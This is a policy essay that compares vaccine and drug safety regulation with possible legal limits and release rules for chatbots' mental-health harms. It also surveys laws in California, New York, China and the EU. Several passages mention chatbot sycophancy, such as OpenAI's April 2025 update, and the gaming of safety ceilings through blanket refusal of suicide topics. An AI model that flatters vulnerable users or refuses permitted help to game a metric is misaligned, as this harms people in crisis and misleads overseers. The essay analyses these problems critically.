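Regulators and researchers are still revising their judgments. On 15 October 2026, the British medicines regulator announced that antidepressant leaflets would carry a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts for patients of all ages (MHRA, *Antidepressants*, 2026). It acted after patients and families questioned whether the existing leaflets were clear enough, and it stressed that the risk wasn't new. Six days later, Pies and a co-author published a review of 13 studies, which concluded that antidepressants appear to protect adults overall and don't increase completed suicides among younger people. A drug with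 these overall effects could still make some patients suicidal in the first weeks.

Regulators can also withdraw a warning. In January 2026, the FDA asked companies to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts from three weight-loss drugs. It had reviewed 91 placebo-controlled trials and a large study of insurance claims and found no increased risk, according to epocrates' *FDA requests removal of suicide warning from GLP-1 drug labels* (2026).

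### Fifteen reports about RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Each year in the late 1990s, it killed 20 to 40 children in the United States and sent more than 50,000 to hospital. The United States licensed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, in August 1998. Infants took three doses, at two, four and six months.

In trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had *intussusception*, in which the bowel folds into itself and can become blocked, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The rate was more than twice as high with the vaccine, but with only six cases the difference wasn't statistically significant. The package insert still listed the condition as a possible side effect, and a federal advisory committee recommended watching for it after launch.

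By 7 July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccine side effects, VAERS, had received 15 reports. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, estimated how many cases would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose:

> expected cases = 1.5 million doses × 1/52 of a year × 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year ≈ 15

Only 12 of the reported cases began within a week of a dose, so the reports alone showed no excess. But CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* warned that many cases go unreported. The agency therefore examined hospital cases from Minnesota and from the health care provider Kaiser Permanente in northern California. In both places, the rate in the week after vaccination was about 300 per 100,000 infants a year, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants at Kaiser. These rates were based on very few cases,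 and the Kaiser data were compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to a fiftyfold increase.

The CDC recommended postponing vaccination anyway. It expected better data within months, and the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so a delay would do little harm. A chatbot developer could use the same reasoning to pause an update on weak evidence of harm if users still have an adequate older version.

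Two larger investigations confirmed the risk. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the risk of intussusception was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose, and the vaccine caused one or two additional cases per 10,000 infants. In October 1999, the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation and the manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew the vaccine. Later estimates are similar. *Rotavirus Vaccines* estimates the risk at one in 4,670 to 9,474 infants, and *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* gives one in 10,000, with a range of one in 5,000 to 12,000.

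The relative increase is much smaller over a longer period. Without the vaccine, between one in 3,000 and one in 2,000 infants have intussusception before their first birthday, so one or two more cases per 10,000 raise the first-year risk by 20–60%. A relative threshold for chatbots would likewise have to specify a period, perhaps a day for a bad answer to someone in crisis and several months for emotional reliance.

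### The same rate where rotavirus kills more children

The CDC explained that intussusception is serious and that doctors believed oral rehydration could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. That reasoning is weaker where children can't easily get treatment. Rotavirus was killing about 600,000 children under five a year worldwide. In *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, the CDC acknowledged that its decision might not apply where the disease was more common.

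The table compares the United States, with about 4 million births and 40 rotavirus deaths a year, with an invented country where rotavirus kills one child in 200. It assumes the vaccine prevents half of the deaths in both.

| Per 10,000 vaccinated infants | United States | Country with many rotavirus deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 0.1 | 50 |
| Deaths prevented | 0.05 | 25 |
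| Additional cases of intussusception | 1–2 | 1–2 |

Even if every additional case in the second country were fatal, the vaccine would save at least 12 children for each one it killed. In the United States, it would cause more deaths than it prevented if just 5% of the additional cases were fatal. But the American decision looks less obvious if hospital stays count too. Vaccinating all 4 million infants would have caused 400 to 800 cases of intussusception, while the trials suggested that the vaccine could prevent almost all rotavirus hospitalisations.

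According to the Nigerian study, RotaShield's withdrawal in the United States delayed efforts against rotavirus worldwide, and *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that researchers needed eight more years to get new vaccines licensed. If RotaShield had reached a tenth of the children who would have died and saved half of them, it would have prevented 30,000 deaths a year. The true figure could be far lower, because poor countries might have been unable to afford the vaccine or might have refused one that American officials no longer recommended.

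### Trials of 60,000 infants

Before licensing RotaShield's successors, RotaTeq and Rotarix, regulators wanted evidence that the new vaccines didn't carry the same risk. Each manufacturer ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk between one in 4,000 and one in 10,000, according to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*. If half the infants received the vaccine, a risk of that size would have caused about three to eight additional cases, but neither trial found an increase.

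Both vaccines nevertheless turned out to carry a smaller risk. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that studies after licensing found one to six additional cases per 100,000 infants in the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil, but no increase in sub-Saharan Africa. It also found no increase with another vaccine in India. Among 30,000 vaccinated infants, the higher risk would add at most about two cases, too few for even these large trials to detect. Health authorities kept using the vaccines, so they evidently tolerated one to six cases per 100,000 after rejecting 10 to 20, although we don't know where between those ranges their limit was.

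### Who can stop a trial

When a company runs a large trial, an independent *data monitoring board* of doctors and statisticians usually helps decide whether the trial is safe to continue. The board sees the results for each group, but the company's staff don't. Before the trial starts, the board and the researchers agree on what counts as a case, when the board will check the results, and which result would stop the trial (a *stopping rule*).

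Suppose a board plans to check a vaccine trial with two equal groups after the first ten cases of intussusception, and to stop if at least nine are in the vaccine group. If the vaccine is harmless, the board would still stop the trial about 1% of the time by chance. If the vaccine makes the condition 20 times as likely, the board would stop the trial 92% of the time, but if it triples the risk, the board would stop only 24% of the time. To catch smaller increases in risk, the board would have to check again later, with stopping limits adjusted for the repeated checks.

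The rule works only if people agree on what a case is. X-rays or other scans confirmed all 15 RotaShield cases reported to VAERS. But the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI disagreed with each other roughly a quarter of the time.

A board for chatbots could receive the number of bad answers from each version in an A/B test, without seeing which version users preferred. With a stopping rule, the board could have blocked OpenAI's April 2025 update despite positive signals from users, if someone had measured sycophancy.

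### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A vaccine stays the same while officials study it, but a chatbot can change within weeks. RotaShield was in use for about nine months before the CDC recommended a pause. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 Instant after four weeks, and a developer can change a system prompt at any time. By the time officials confirmed a harm, the version that caused it might no longer be in use. But in April 2025 OpenAI restored an older version in about a day, while families waited years for a new rotavirus vaccine.

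Chatbots also have no fixed dose. Investigators of the rotavirus vaccine could look at the two weeks after each of its three doses, but a ChatGPT user might send one message a month or a hundred a night. Heavy users may have been less well than light users before they started using it.

The antidepressant warning relied on doctors to monitor young patients. According to *Suicide in pediatrics*, it recommended seeing them weekly for the first four weeks, every two weeks for the next four, and again at twelve weeks. Nobody examines people before they open ChatGPT or arranges to see them again, so a warning on the screen might reach only the person in crisis. However, a developer can check every message for signs of danger, while a doctor can't monitor patients this closely between appointments.

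Reports of individual cases are also much less useful for chatbots. Vaccine manufacturers must pass on every side effect reported to them, and CDC staff phoned doctors and parents for details. But a doctor who treats someone after a suicide attempt may never learn what a chatbot wrote. Intussusception is also so rare, affecting only about two infants in 100,000 in any two weeks, that a twentyfold increase stands out. Suicidal planning is far more common. If a new version of ChatGPT led one more user in 10,000 to plan suicide in a given week, the share showing signs of it would rise only from 0.15% to 0.16%.

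Doctors' reports would never reveal such an increase, but an A/B test with 8 million users per version could, though it would count only what people write to ChatGPT. Kaiser could compare infants' vaccination records with their hospital diagnoses. A chatbot developer would need a similar link to medical records, with users' consent, to find out how many of these users were later injured or died.

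## What the laws require: procedures or harm limits

A developer could run trials as large as those for the rotavirus vaccines and still have no legal limit to compare the results with. California, New York, Illinois, China and the European Union all regulate how chatbots affect mental health. As of December 2026, none of them sets a maximum rate of bad replies or injuries, and no other jurisdiction appears to have set one. Most of their rules are *process duties*, which require a company to have a protocol, test, report or audit but don't require a particular result. The laws do contain numbers, but these control time, memory or size:

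| Law | Number | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (2025) | 3 hours | How often a companion chatbot must remind users that it isn't human |
| New York, Article 48 (2026) | 12 hours | How long a chatbot may draw on what a minor told it about their health or personal life |
| California, SB 1119 (2026) | 2 hours a day | Default limit on a child's use |
| China, rules on human-like services (2026) | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | When a growing service needs a safety assessment |
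| EU, Digital Services Act (2022) | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Which platforms must assess their risks to society |

### California's suicide protocol

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, and some bots in video games and smart speakers. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how its maker advertises it, so it probably includes ChatGPT. According to California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), trade groups objected that people are much less likely to mistake a general-purpose model for a human, and asked whether a mock job interview would count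 as meeting a user's social needs.

An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details on its website.

This rule blocks a chatbot if its operator has no protocol, but the text sets no minimum for how well the protocol must work. If an operator's protocol recognised 60% of suicidal users this year and only 40% after an update, the operator would still have a protocol, though a court might decide that one this poor doesn't meet the law.

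People who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The trade groups called this overly punitive because a glitch that delayed a routine reminder could lead to a lawsuit. But a family whose child received a terrible reply may have no claim under the law, since its text doesn't make a single bad reply a violation if the operator maintained its protocol.

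### Why a count of referrals is ambiguous

From 1 July 2027, operators must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and states how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from these reports. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators that they will need logs from which they can count referrals accurately.

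Even an accurate count is hard to interpret, because it rises both when more users are in crisis and when the operator gets better at noticing them. In this invented example, the chatbot gives at most one referral per conversation:

| | Conversations with suicidal thoughts | Share that get a referral | False alarms | Referrals reported | Conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 60% | 10,000 | 70,000 | 40,000 |
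| More users in crisis | 150,000 | 60% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Better detection | 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| More false alarms | 100,000 | 60% | 40,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |

The last three rows would look identical in the state's published data, although the number of people who got no referral ranges from 10,000 to 60,000.

The count also includes every repeat referral given to the same person, and doesn't reflect what else the chatbot wrote. In its response to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Raine died, but if OpenAI is right, his conversations would have added more than 100 to the count.

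The law limits the report to the listed information, so operators can't clarify the number there by adding their user count, the share of missed cases or the date of a model change. The text also doesn't specify whether referrals to people outside California count. Another clause requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but operators don't have to report the results.

An earlier version of the bill would have required different figures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis from July, lists counts of how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. It also lists regular audits by an independent third party. By September, the referral count had replaced both figures, and the final law does not require audits.

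Losing the first count probably made little difference, because it would equal the number of referrals if every detection led to one. The second count was closer to a count of failures, but it would also have been misleading, because a chatbot that asks a desperate user whether they are thinking of suicide may be doing what a good counsellor would do.

### Adam's Law and the vetoed ban

Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill. California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, or of having sexually explicit interactions with them. This is close to a limit of zero. No test can prove that a chatbot will never fail in these ways, and a company that publishes a failure rate above zero has shown that its chatbot can. Newsom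 warned that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

Adam's Law regulates releases more directly than SB 243. From July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each covered harm, and the operator must take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds. The law counts an update as substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance (full text on GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). That would probably include the move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and perhaps a personality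 change like the one in April 2025.

The law defines covered harms as those "caused by the child's use" of the chatbot, and a pre-release test can't measure such attributable harm. Psychological harm must also be severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A company might argue that this excludes delusions that only an unusually vulnerable child would develop.

The law's audit rule comes closest to a threshold. Large operators need a first independent audit by January 2029, or before their first chatbot becomes public if that is later, and then one every two years. After the first audit, they also need one before releasing any substantial modification whose risk assessment "shows an increased child safety risk". This last requirement works like a relative threshold with a margin of zero, except that crossing it leads to an audit instead of blocking the release.

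The text doesn't specify how large or how certain the increase must be. On OpenAI's under-18 tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance but much better on eating disorders, so it's unclear whether it counts as an increased risk. If any measured increase counts, nearly every release will need an audit. With six independent tests and no real change, the new version would look worse on at least one of them 98% of the time. If only statistically significant increases count, an operator can avoid audits by running tests too small to detect them.

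The auditors then check whether the operator has followed policies that comply with the law. They must describe the operator's tests of its safeguards but don't have to run their own, and the law doesn't set a safety score the chatbot must reach. EY's audit of Meta had a similar gap. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers many specialised companion apps.

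Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Harmed children and their parents can also sue over failures such as a missing crisis protocol, but not over a poor risk assessment. Another of Newsom's new laws allows penalties of up to $1 million per child against large social media companies whose negligence harms children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

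The law may also produce better evidence about individual cases. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Investigators could use those records to study how the chatbot contributed to the harm, which OpenAI's weekly percentages can't show.

According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start in July. It also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, such as break reminders. That deletion has no delayed start, so there appears to be a gap before most of the new requirements begin.

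### New York and Illinois

New York's first companion law, Article 47, took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and for referring users to crisis services. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't define what is reasonable beyond those referrals, or what counts as an "expression" of self-harm.

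Article 47 is narrower than SB 243. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a personal dialogue. A chatbot that never asks such questions would fall outside the law. The law requires no annual report, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, however many people the chatbot fails, so a large company might find it cheaper to pay than to comply.

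Governor Kathy Hochul signed Article 48 on 28 October 2026. From January 2027 it will instead ban "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to minors, including many general-purpose ones. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) lists features that cause the chatbot, at any point in a conversation, to flatter the user, claim emotions, encourage isolation or promote suicide.

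This could be the strictest harm limit. Read literally, "at any point" means that one flattering reply to a 15-year-old would violate the law. If a chatbot sends minors in New York a million replies a day and 0.1% of them are flattering, it would break the rule 1,000 times a day. A court might instead decide that the law bans designing a chatbot to flatter, and that an occasional compliment doesn't make a feature unsafe. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

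Because every chatbot breaks a zero limit, the attorney general has to choose which companies to pursue. A failure rate would help with that choice, but the law, as Legal 500 describes it, doesn't include one.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, from August 2025, regulates who may provide therapy. It prohibits AI from conducting therapeutic communication with clients or making treatment decisions on its own, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. As with the FDA's rules on medical devices, much depends on what the company claims. A company that offered a chatbot as a therapist would break the law even if the chatbot never failed. A general chatbot that fails often may fall outside the law because its maker doesn't offer it as therapy.

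### China and the European Union

China's rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Five agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), the rules do not cover ordinary customer service bots, question-answering tools and work assistants.

A company must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must do the same when it launches a human-like service or adds human-like functions, when new technology substantially changes the service, or when the service may endanger national security or the public interest.

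A trigger based on size makes some sense, because a service with a fixed failure rate harms more people as it grows. But under the listed conditions, growth from 100,000 to 100 million users triggers no further assessment unless something else changes.

In another briefing, Han Kun (2026) reports that the Chinese rules also require a service to respond to a user's extreme emotions with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly faces a threat to their life or health, the company must take further steps, including contacting a guardian or emergency contact if necessary. The briefings mention no minimum share of such users that a company must identify.

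The European Union's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers certain practices and sets no tolerated rate of harm. The Act also requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society.

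The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, from July 2025, comes closer to setting a threshold. Companies that sign it promise to define their own measurable levels of systemic risk and to decide in advance which are acceptable. The code's category of harmful manipulation mainly covers influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers. A company could also treat suicide or psychosis as a risk to public health, but the code sets no limit for either. Signatories must report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's mental health, but first they have to learn of the harm and link it to their model.

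The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess serious negative consequences for users' physical and mental wellbeing every year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They must also have an independent audit every year, and can be fined up to 6% of worldwide revenue. These duties apply to a chatbot only if it counts as a platform or search engine and has enough users. The Act leaves the company and regulators to judge which risks are acceptable.

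### What product-liability law compares

Courts can also influence releases by making companies pay for defective designs. In California, someone injured by a product can argue that its design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Under the second test, once the person shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design. The jury considers how severe and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost or made worse. Many other states require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design.

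A harm rate is relevant to whether a design is defective, but no particular rate makes it so automatically. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,250 serious harms a year, as in the first worked example, and routing more conversations to a safer model would prevent a tenth of them. If the change cost $100 million a year, or $800,000 per harm prevented, a jury might well find it unreasonable not to make it. At $10 billion, or $80 million per harm, the same jury might accept the existing design. Juries don't have to use such a formula, but it shows why a court could find a chatbot with a low harm rate defective and accept one with a higher rate, if the first chatbot's harms would cost less to prevent.

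The first major test was Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google, filed after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury weighed the app's risks against its benefits.

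Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son information about suicide methods that he used. Their claims were still allegations when Newsom signed Adam's Law. The parents have to show that ChatGPT's design contributed to his death, not that ChatGPT fails often, and a production rate of 5 failures per 100,000 turns can't establish whether it did.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely on consumer-protection law. They accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to the Associated Press. Published rates could matter more in such cases, because a court may compare what OpenAI told the public with its own test results. The sums at stake can be large. In the states' case against Meta, the company agreed in August 2026 to pay California and 28 other states up to $18 billion and to strengthen its protections for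 children, Education Week reports.

Lawsuits give companies reasons both to measure harm and to avoid measuring it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after finding a significant regression in self-harm tests. If a user later died, the family's lawyers would probably quote that finding. A company might decide it is safer not to run such tests, but a jury could hold it responsible for failing to look for an obvious danger.

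### Should the law set a number?

The main advantage of a numeric limit is that a company can't meet it with paperwork. SB 243 wouldn't have stopped the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could maintain its protocol while the share of failing replies in the self-harm test tripled. A legal limit on that share might have stopped the release. Outsiders could check compliance if they had access to the conversations. A company also couldn't lower its standards just because a competitor was about to release a new model.

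A legal limit on harm rates would require every company to measure the same thing, and even OpenAI's own scores for a single model changed from one system card to the next. The law would therefore have to specify the test conversations, the grader and the version of each. Legislators would also have to keep these specifications up to date. They can act quickly when they want to, as they did when they replaced SB 243's rules for minors within a year.

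A limit could also penalize companies that look carefully for harm. If two chatbots each give 1,000 bad replies and one company's grader catches 900 while the other's catches 300, the more careful company's chatbot will appear three times as harmful. Laws that reward a low number are vulnerable to the same Goodhart effects as Meta's prevalence figures.

Small companies may be unable to measure rare failures. At OpenAI's rate, about 75 of a companion app's 50,000 weekly users would show signs of suicidal planning each week, and one or two of them would get a bad reply at the 2% failure rate from the worked example. The company would need years to detect a moderate change in the failure rate. It could still write a crisis protocol, test it on simulated conversations and have a clinician review the results. But required procedures can also be expensive. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and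 Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* reports that business groups called Adam's Law "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and that one group warned of disproportionate costs for startups.

Process duties can also cover problems that no one can measure yet. A duty to take reasonable measures against flattery applies to new forms of flattery that existing graders miss, and courts can expect more as better safeguards become available. But "reasonable" may come to mean whatever most companies already do. If they all fail 8% of suicidal users, none will look unreasonable compared with the others.

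### A reported rate that triggers an investigation

A law could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to report a failure rate and having the regulator investigate when that rate is high or rising. The regulator could then examine the conversations before deciding whether to demand changes, and nobody would have to prove in advance that a particular rate is unacceptable.

Suppose a large chatbot normally fails in 5 of every 100,000 turns. Each quarter, the company grades 200,000 turns, which should contain about 10 failures, and the regulator investigates if there are 15 or more. If the true failure rate doubles, this rule would trigger an investigation about 90% of the time. If the rate stays the same, there would still be about an 8% chance of a false alarm each quarter, and a 29% chance of at least one a year. That risk may be acceptable if a false alarm only requires the company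 to cooperate with the regulator for a few weeks, but it would be a serious drawback if each one withdrew a model that people depend on.

An investigation can also resolve some ambiguities in California's referral count, because the regulator could find out whether the grader had changed or more users were in crisis. The company should have to report its grader's sensitivity. Otherwise, it could avoid investigations by using a grader that detects few cases. To encourage honest measurement, the law could impose larger penalties for failing to measure or hiding results than for reporting a high rate.

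California's reports and audits and China's assessments already provide parts of such a system. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The orders were part of a study and set no limit on harm, but the commission could use the same power to request failure rates in a common format.

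The trigger for an investigation might still become a limit in practice. If being investigated damages a company's share price or its position in a lawsuit, managers will hold back any update likely to lead to an investigation, including updates that are safer overall but worse in one category. The regulator also needs enough clinicians and engineers to investigate quickly, because a quarterly report might arrive after the model it describes is no longer in use.

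## Six possible rules for blocking a release

A regulator that investigates a high failure rate still has to decide what should happen to the model. A release rule would settle this in advance. There are at least six ways to write one:

| Rule | Block or withdraw the new version if | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling | Its failure rate exceeds a fixed value | Failure rate of the new version |
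| No-worse rule | Its failure rate exceeds the old version's by more than a set margin | Failure rates of both versions, from the same grader |
| Harm cap | Replies per week × failure rate × chance of serious harm per failure exceeds a fixed number | Failure rate, usage and the harm each failure causes |
| Weighted score | The changes in all failure rates, each multiplied by a severity weight, add up to more than zero | Failure rates of both versions in every category, and agreed weights |
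| Benefit–risk test | It brings too few additional benefits for each additional serious harm | Measured benefits and harms of both versions |
| Automatic rollback | Failures in a graded sample reach a fixed count after launch | Fast grading of real use, and an old version ready to restore |

GPT-5.4 is a useful test case because its failure rates moved in different directions. Williams and colleagues found that, in real use, emotional reliance failures rose from 12.6 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. Mental health failures rose from 3.5 to 5.2, while self-harm failures fell from 5.1 to 3.7.

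### What counts as an acceptable risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Britain, has set numerical limits on the risk of death. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) describes three principles that regulators use. Under an equity principle, nobody should face more than a certain risk. Under a utility principle, regulators compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents, and under a technology principle, they require state-of-the-art controls.

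HSE combines all three. Above an upper limit, it considers a risk unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions. Below a lower limit, it considers the risk broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company must keep the risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. The lower limit is 1 in 1,000,000 for both.

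Whether a chatbot meets such limits depends on which users the risk is averaged over. The first worked example had 24 serious harms a week among 800 million users, or about 1,250 a year. Averaged over all users, the annual risk is 1.6 in a million, close to HSE's lower limit. But if the same 1.2 million people are in crisis every week, their risk is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the upper limit for the public. The example's inputs are invented and its harms include more than deaths, so it can't show whether ChatGPT meets HSE's limits.

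Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard. For a chatbot, this could be a depressed 15-year-old who writes to it every night. The principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) would also require a developer to add cheap safeguards, such as sending risky conversations to a safer model, even if the failure rate was already below the limit.

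### An absolute ceiling

Suppose a developer sets ceilings of 20 failures per 100,000 turns for emotional reliance, 5 for mental health and 5 for self-harm. GPT-5.4 fails clearly on emotional reliance, fails narrowly on mental health and passes on self-harm. If the upper end of the plausible range must also stay below the ceiling, the model fails on self-harm too, because its range for self-harm extends to 5.4.

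A ceiling is appealing because it doesn't become easier to meet when the previous model was bad. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found such limits in many industries. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The paper is about large-scale dangers from AI, such as cyberattacks, but much of its reasoning also applies to mental health.

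*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives its top grade only to systems with no more than 0.1% unsafe answers. The hazards it covers include suicide and self-harm. The 0.1% ceiling determines a grade rather than a release decision, and it applies to test prompts, so it can't be compared with 5 failures per 100,000 ordinary turns. The benchmark's error band can also span several grades. A developer could allow for this error by aiming well below the ceiling, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI companies often omit such safety margins.

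The easiest way to game a ceiling is to make the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all. *AILuminate* prohibits developers from tuning a system to refuse questions on the topics it tests, and it can permanently ban a system for breaking its rules. A developer could also hide an increase in one category by merging it with others. GPT-5.4's three rates add up to 41, so it would pass a combined ceiling of 50 even though its emotional reliance failures more than doubled. American regulators merged categories for rocket launches, according to Koessler and colleagues. They replaced separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

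A chatbot can meet a single ceiling for all users and still harm minors or people with psychosis at a much higher rate. Other industries have stricter limits where vulnerable people are present. For example, the limits for American oil and gas facilities are stricter near schools and hospitals. A chatbot developer could set a stricter limit for minors, but it would have to grade a separate sample of their conversations.

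Someone still has to choose the ceiling. HSE based its limit for accidents with many deaths on the industrial sites at Canvey Island, near London. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. A regulator could similarly ask clinicians and users which existing chatbot they consider just tolerable, and set the ceiling at that chatbot's failure rate.

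### No worse than the previous version

With a margin of 20%, the no-worse rule blocks GPT-5.4 on emotional reliance, where failures rose by 155%, but passes it on self-harm, where they fell. On mental health, the measured rise of 49% exceeds the margin but could be due to chance. These results use only the measured rates. A strict non-inferiority test would also fail GPT-5.4 on self-harm, because its true failure rate could plausibly be 1.5 times GPT-5.2's.

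Drug regulators and Spotify already use rules of this kind. The main reason to use one for chatbots is that users already have the old version, so they lose little if a worse one never arrives. But a percentage margin allows the most additional failures where the model already fails most often. A 20% margin allows 2.5 more failures per 100,000 turns for emotional reliance, but 0.7 for mental health. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

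The rule can also miss harm to a small group. If minors send 5% of messages, their failure rate could rise fivefold while the overall rate rises by only 20%.

A developer can also make a model much worse in small steps. Suppose each of five releases has 20% more emotional reliance failures than the one before:

| Version | Failures per 100,000 turns | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
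|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.6 | | |
| Release 1 | 15.1 | +20% | +20% |
| Release 2 | 18.1 | +20% | +44% |
| Release 3 | 21.8 | +20% | +73% |
| Release 4 | 26.1 | +20% | +107% |
| Release 5 | 31.4 | +20% | +149% |

The rule allows every release, even though the last one fails about 2.5 times as often as the original. Its failure rate is almost the same as that of GPT-5.4, which the rule would have blocked because the same increase came in one step.

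In drug development, this kind of drift is called *bio-creep*. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated repeated company updates to medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies.

The remedy is to compare every release with a fixed reference version. In the table, this would allow Release 1 but block Release 2. The developer has to keep the reference version running and have it answer current conversations, because its old scores can't be fairly compared with new ones when graders and users change.

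With a fixed reference, if one release cut the rate from 12.6 to 6, a later one could raise it to 15.1 and still pass. To prevent this, a developer could require each release to stay within the margin of both the reference and the current version, and lower the reference once an improvement has lasted several months. Waiting would reduce the penalty for improving a model just before replacing it, which was a problem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

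Bad versions can also pass by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly approving an unacceptable version, a developer that submits 20 such versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. Feng and colleagues designed policies that limit these errors across a series of updates, and in their simulations these policies still approved most of the useful updates.

They also define an acceptable update as one that stays within the margin on every measure and improves on at least one. By this definition, GPT-5.4's better self-harm rate can't compensate for its worse emotional reliance rate.

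### A cap on expected harms

A harm cap limits the number of people harmed, so the permitted failure rate falls as usage grows. Aviation regulators make a similar calculation. When a fault turns up in an aircraft type, the Federal Aviation Administration can estimate how many fatal events it would cause across the fleet if nobody corrected it, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

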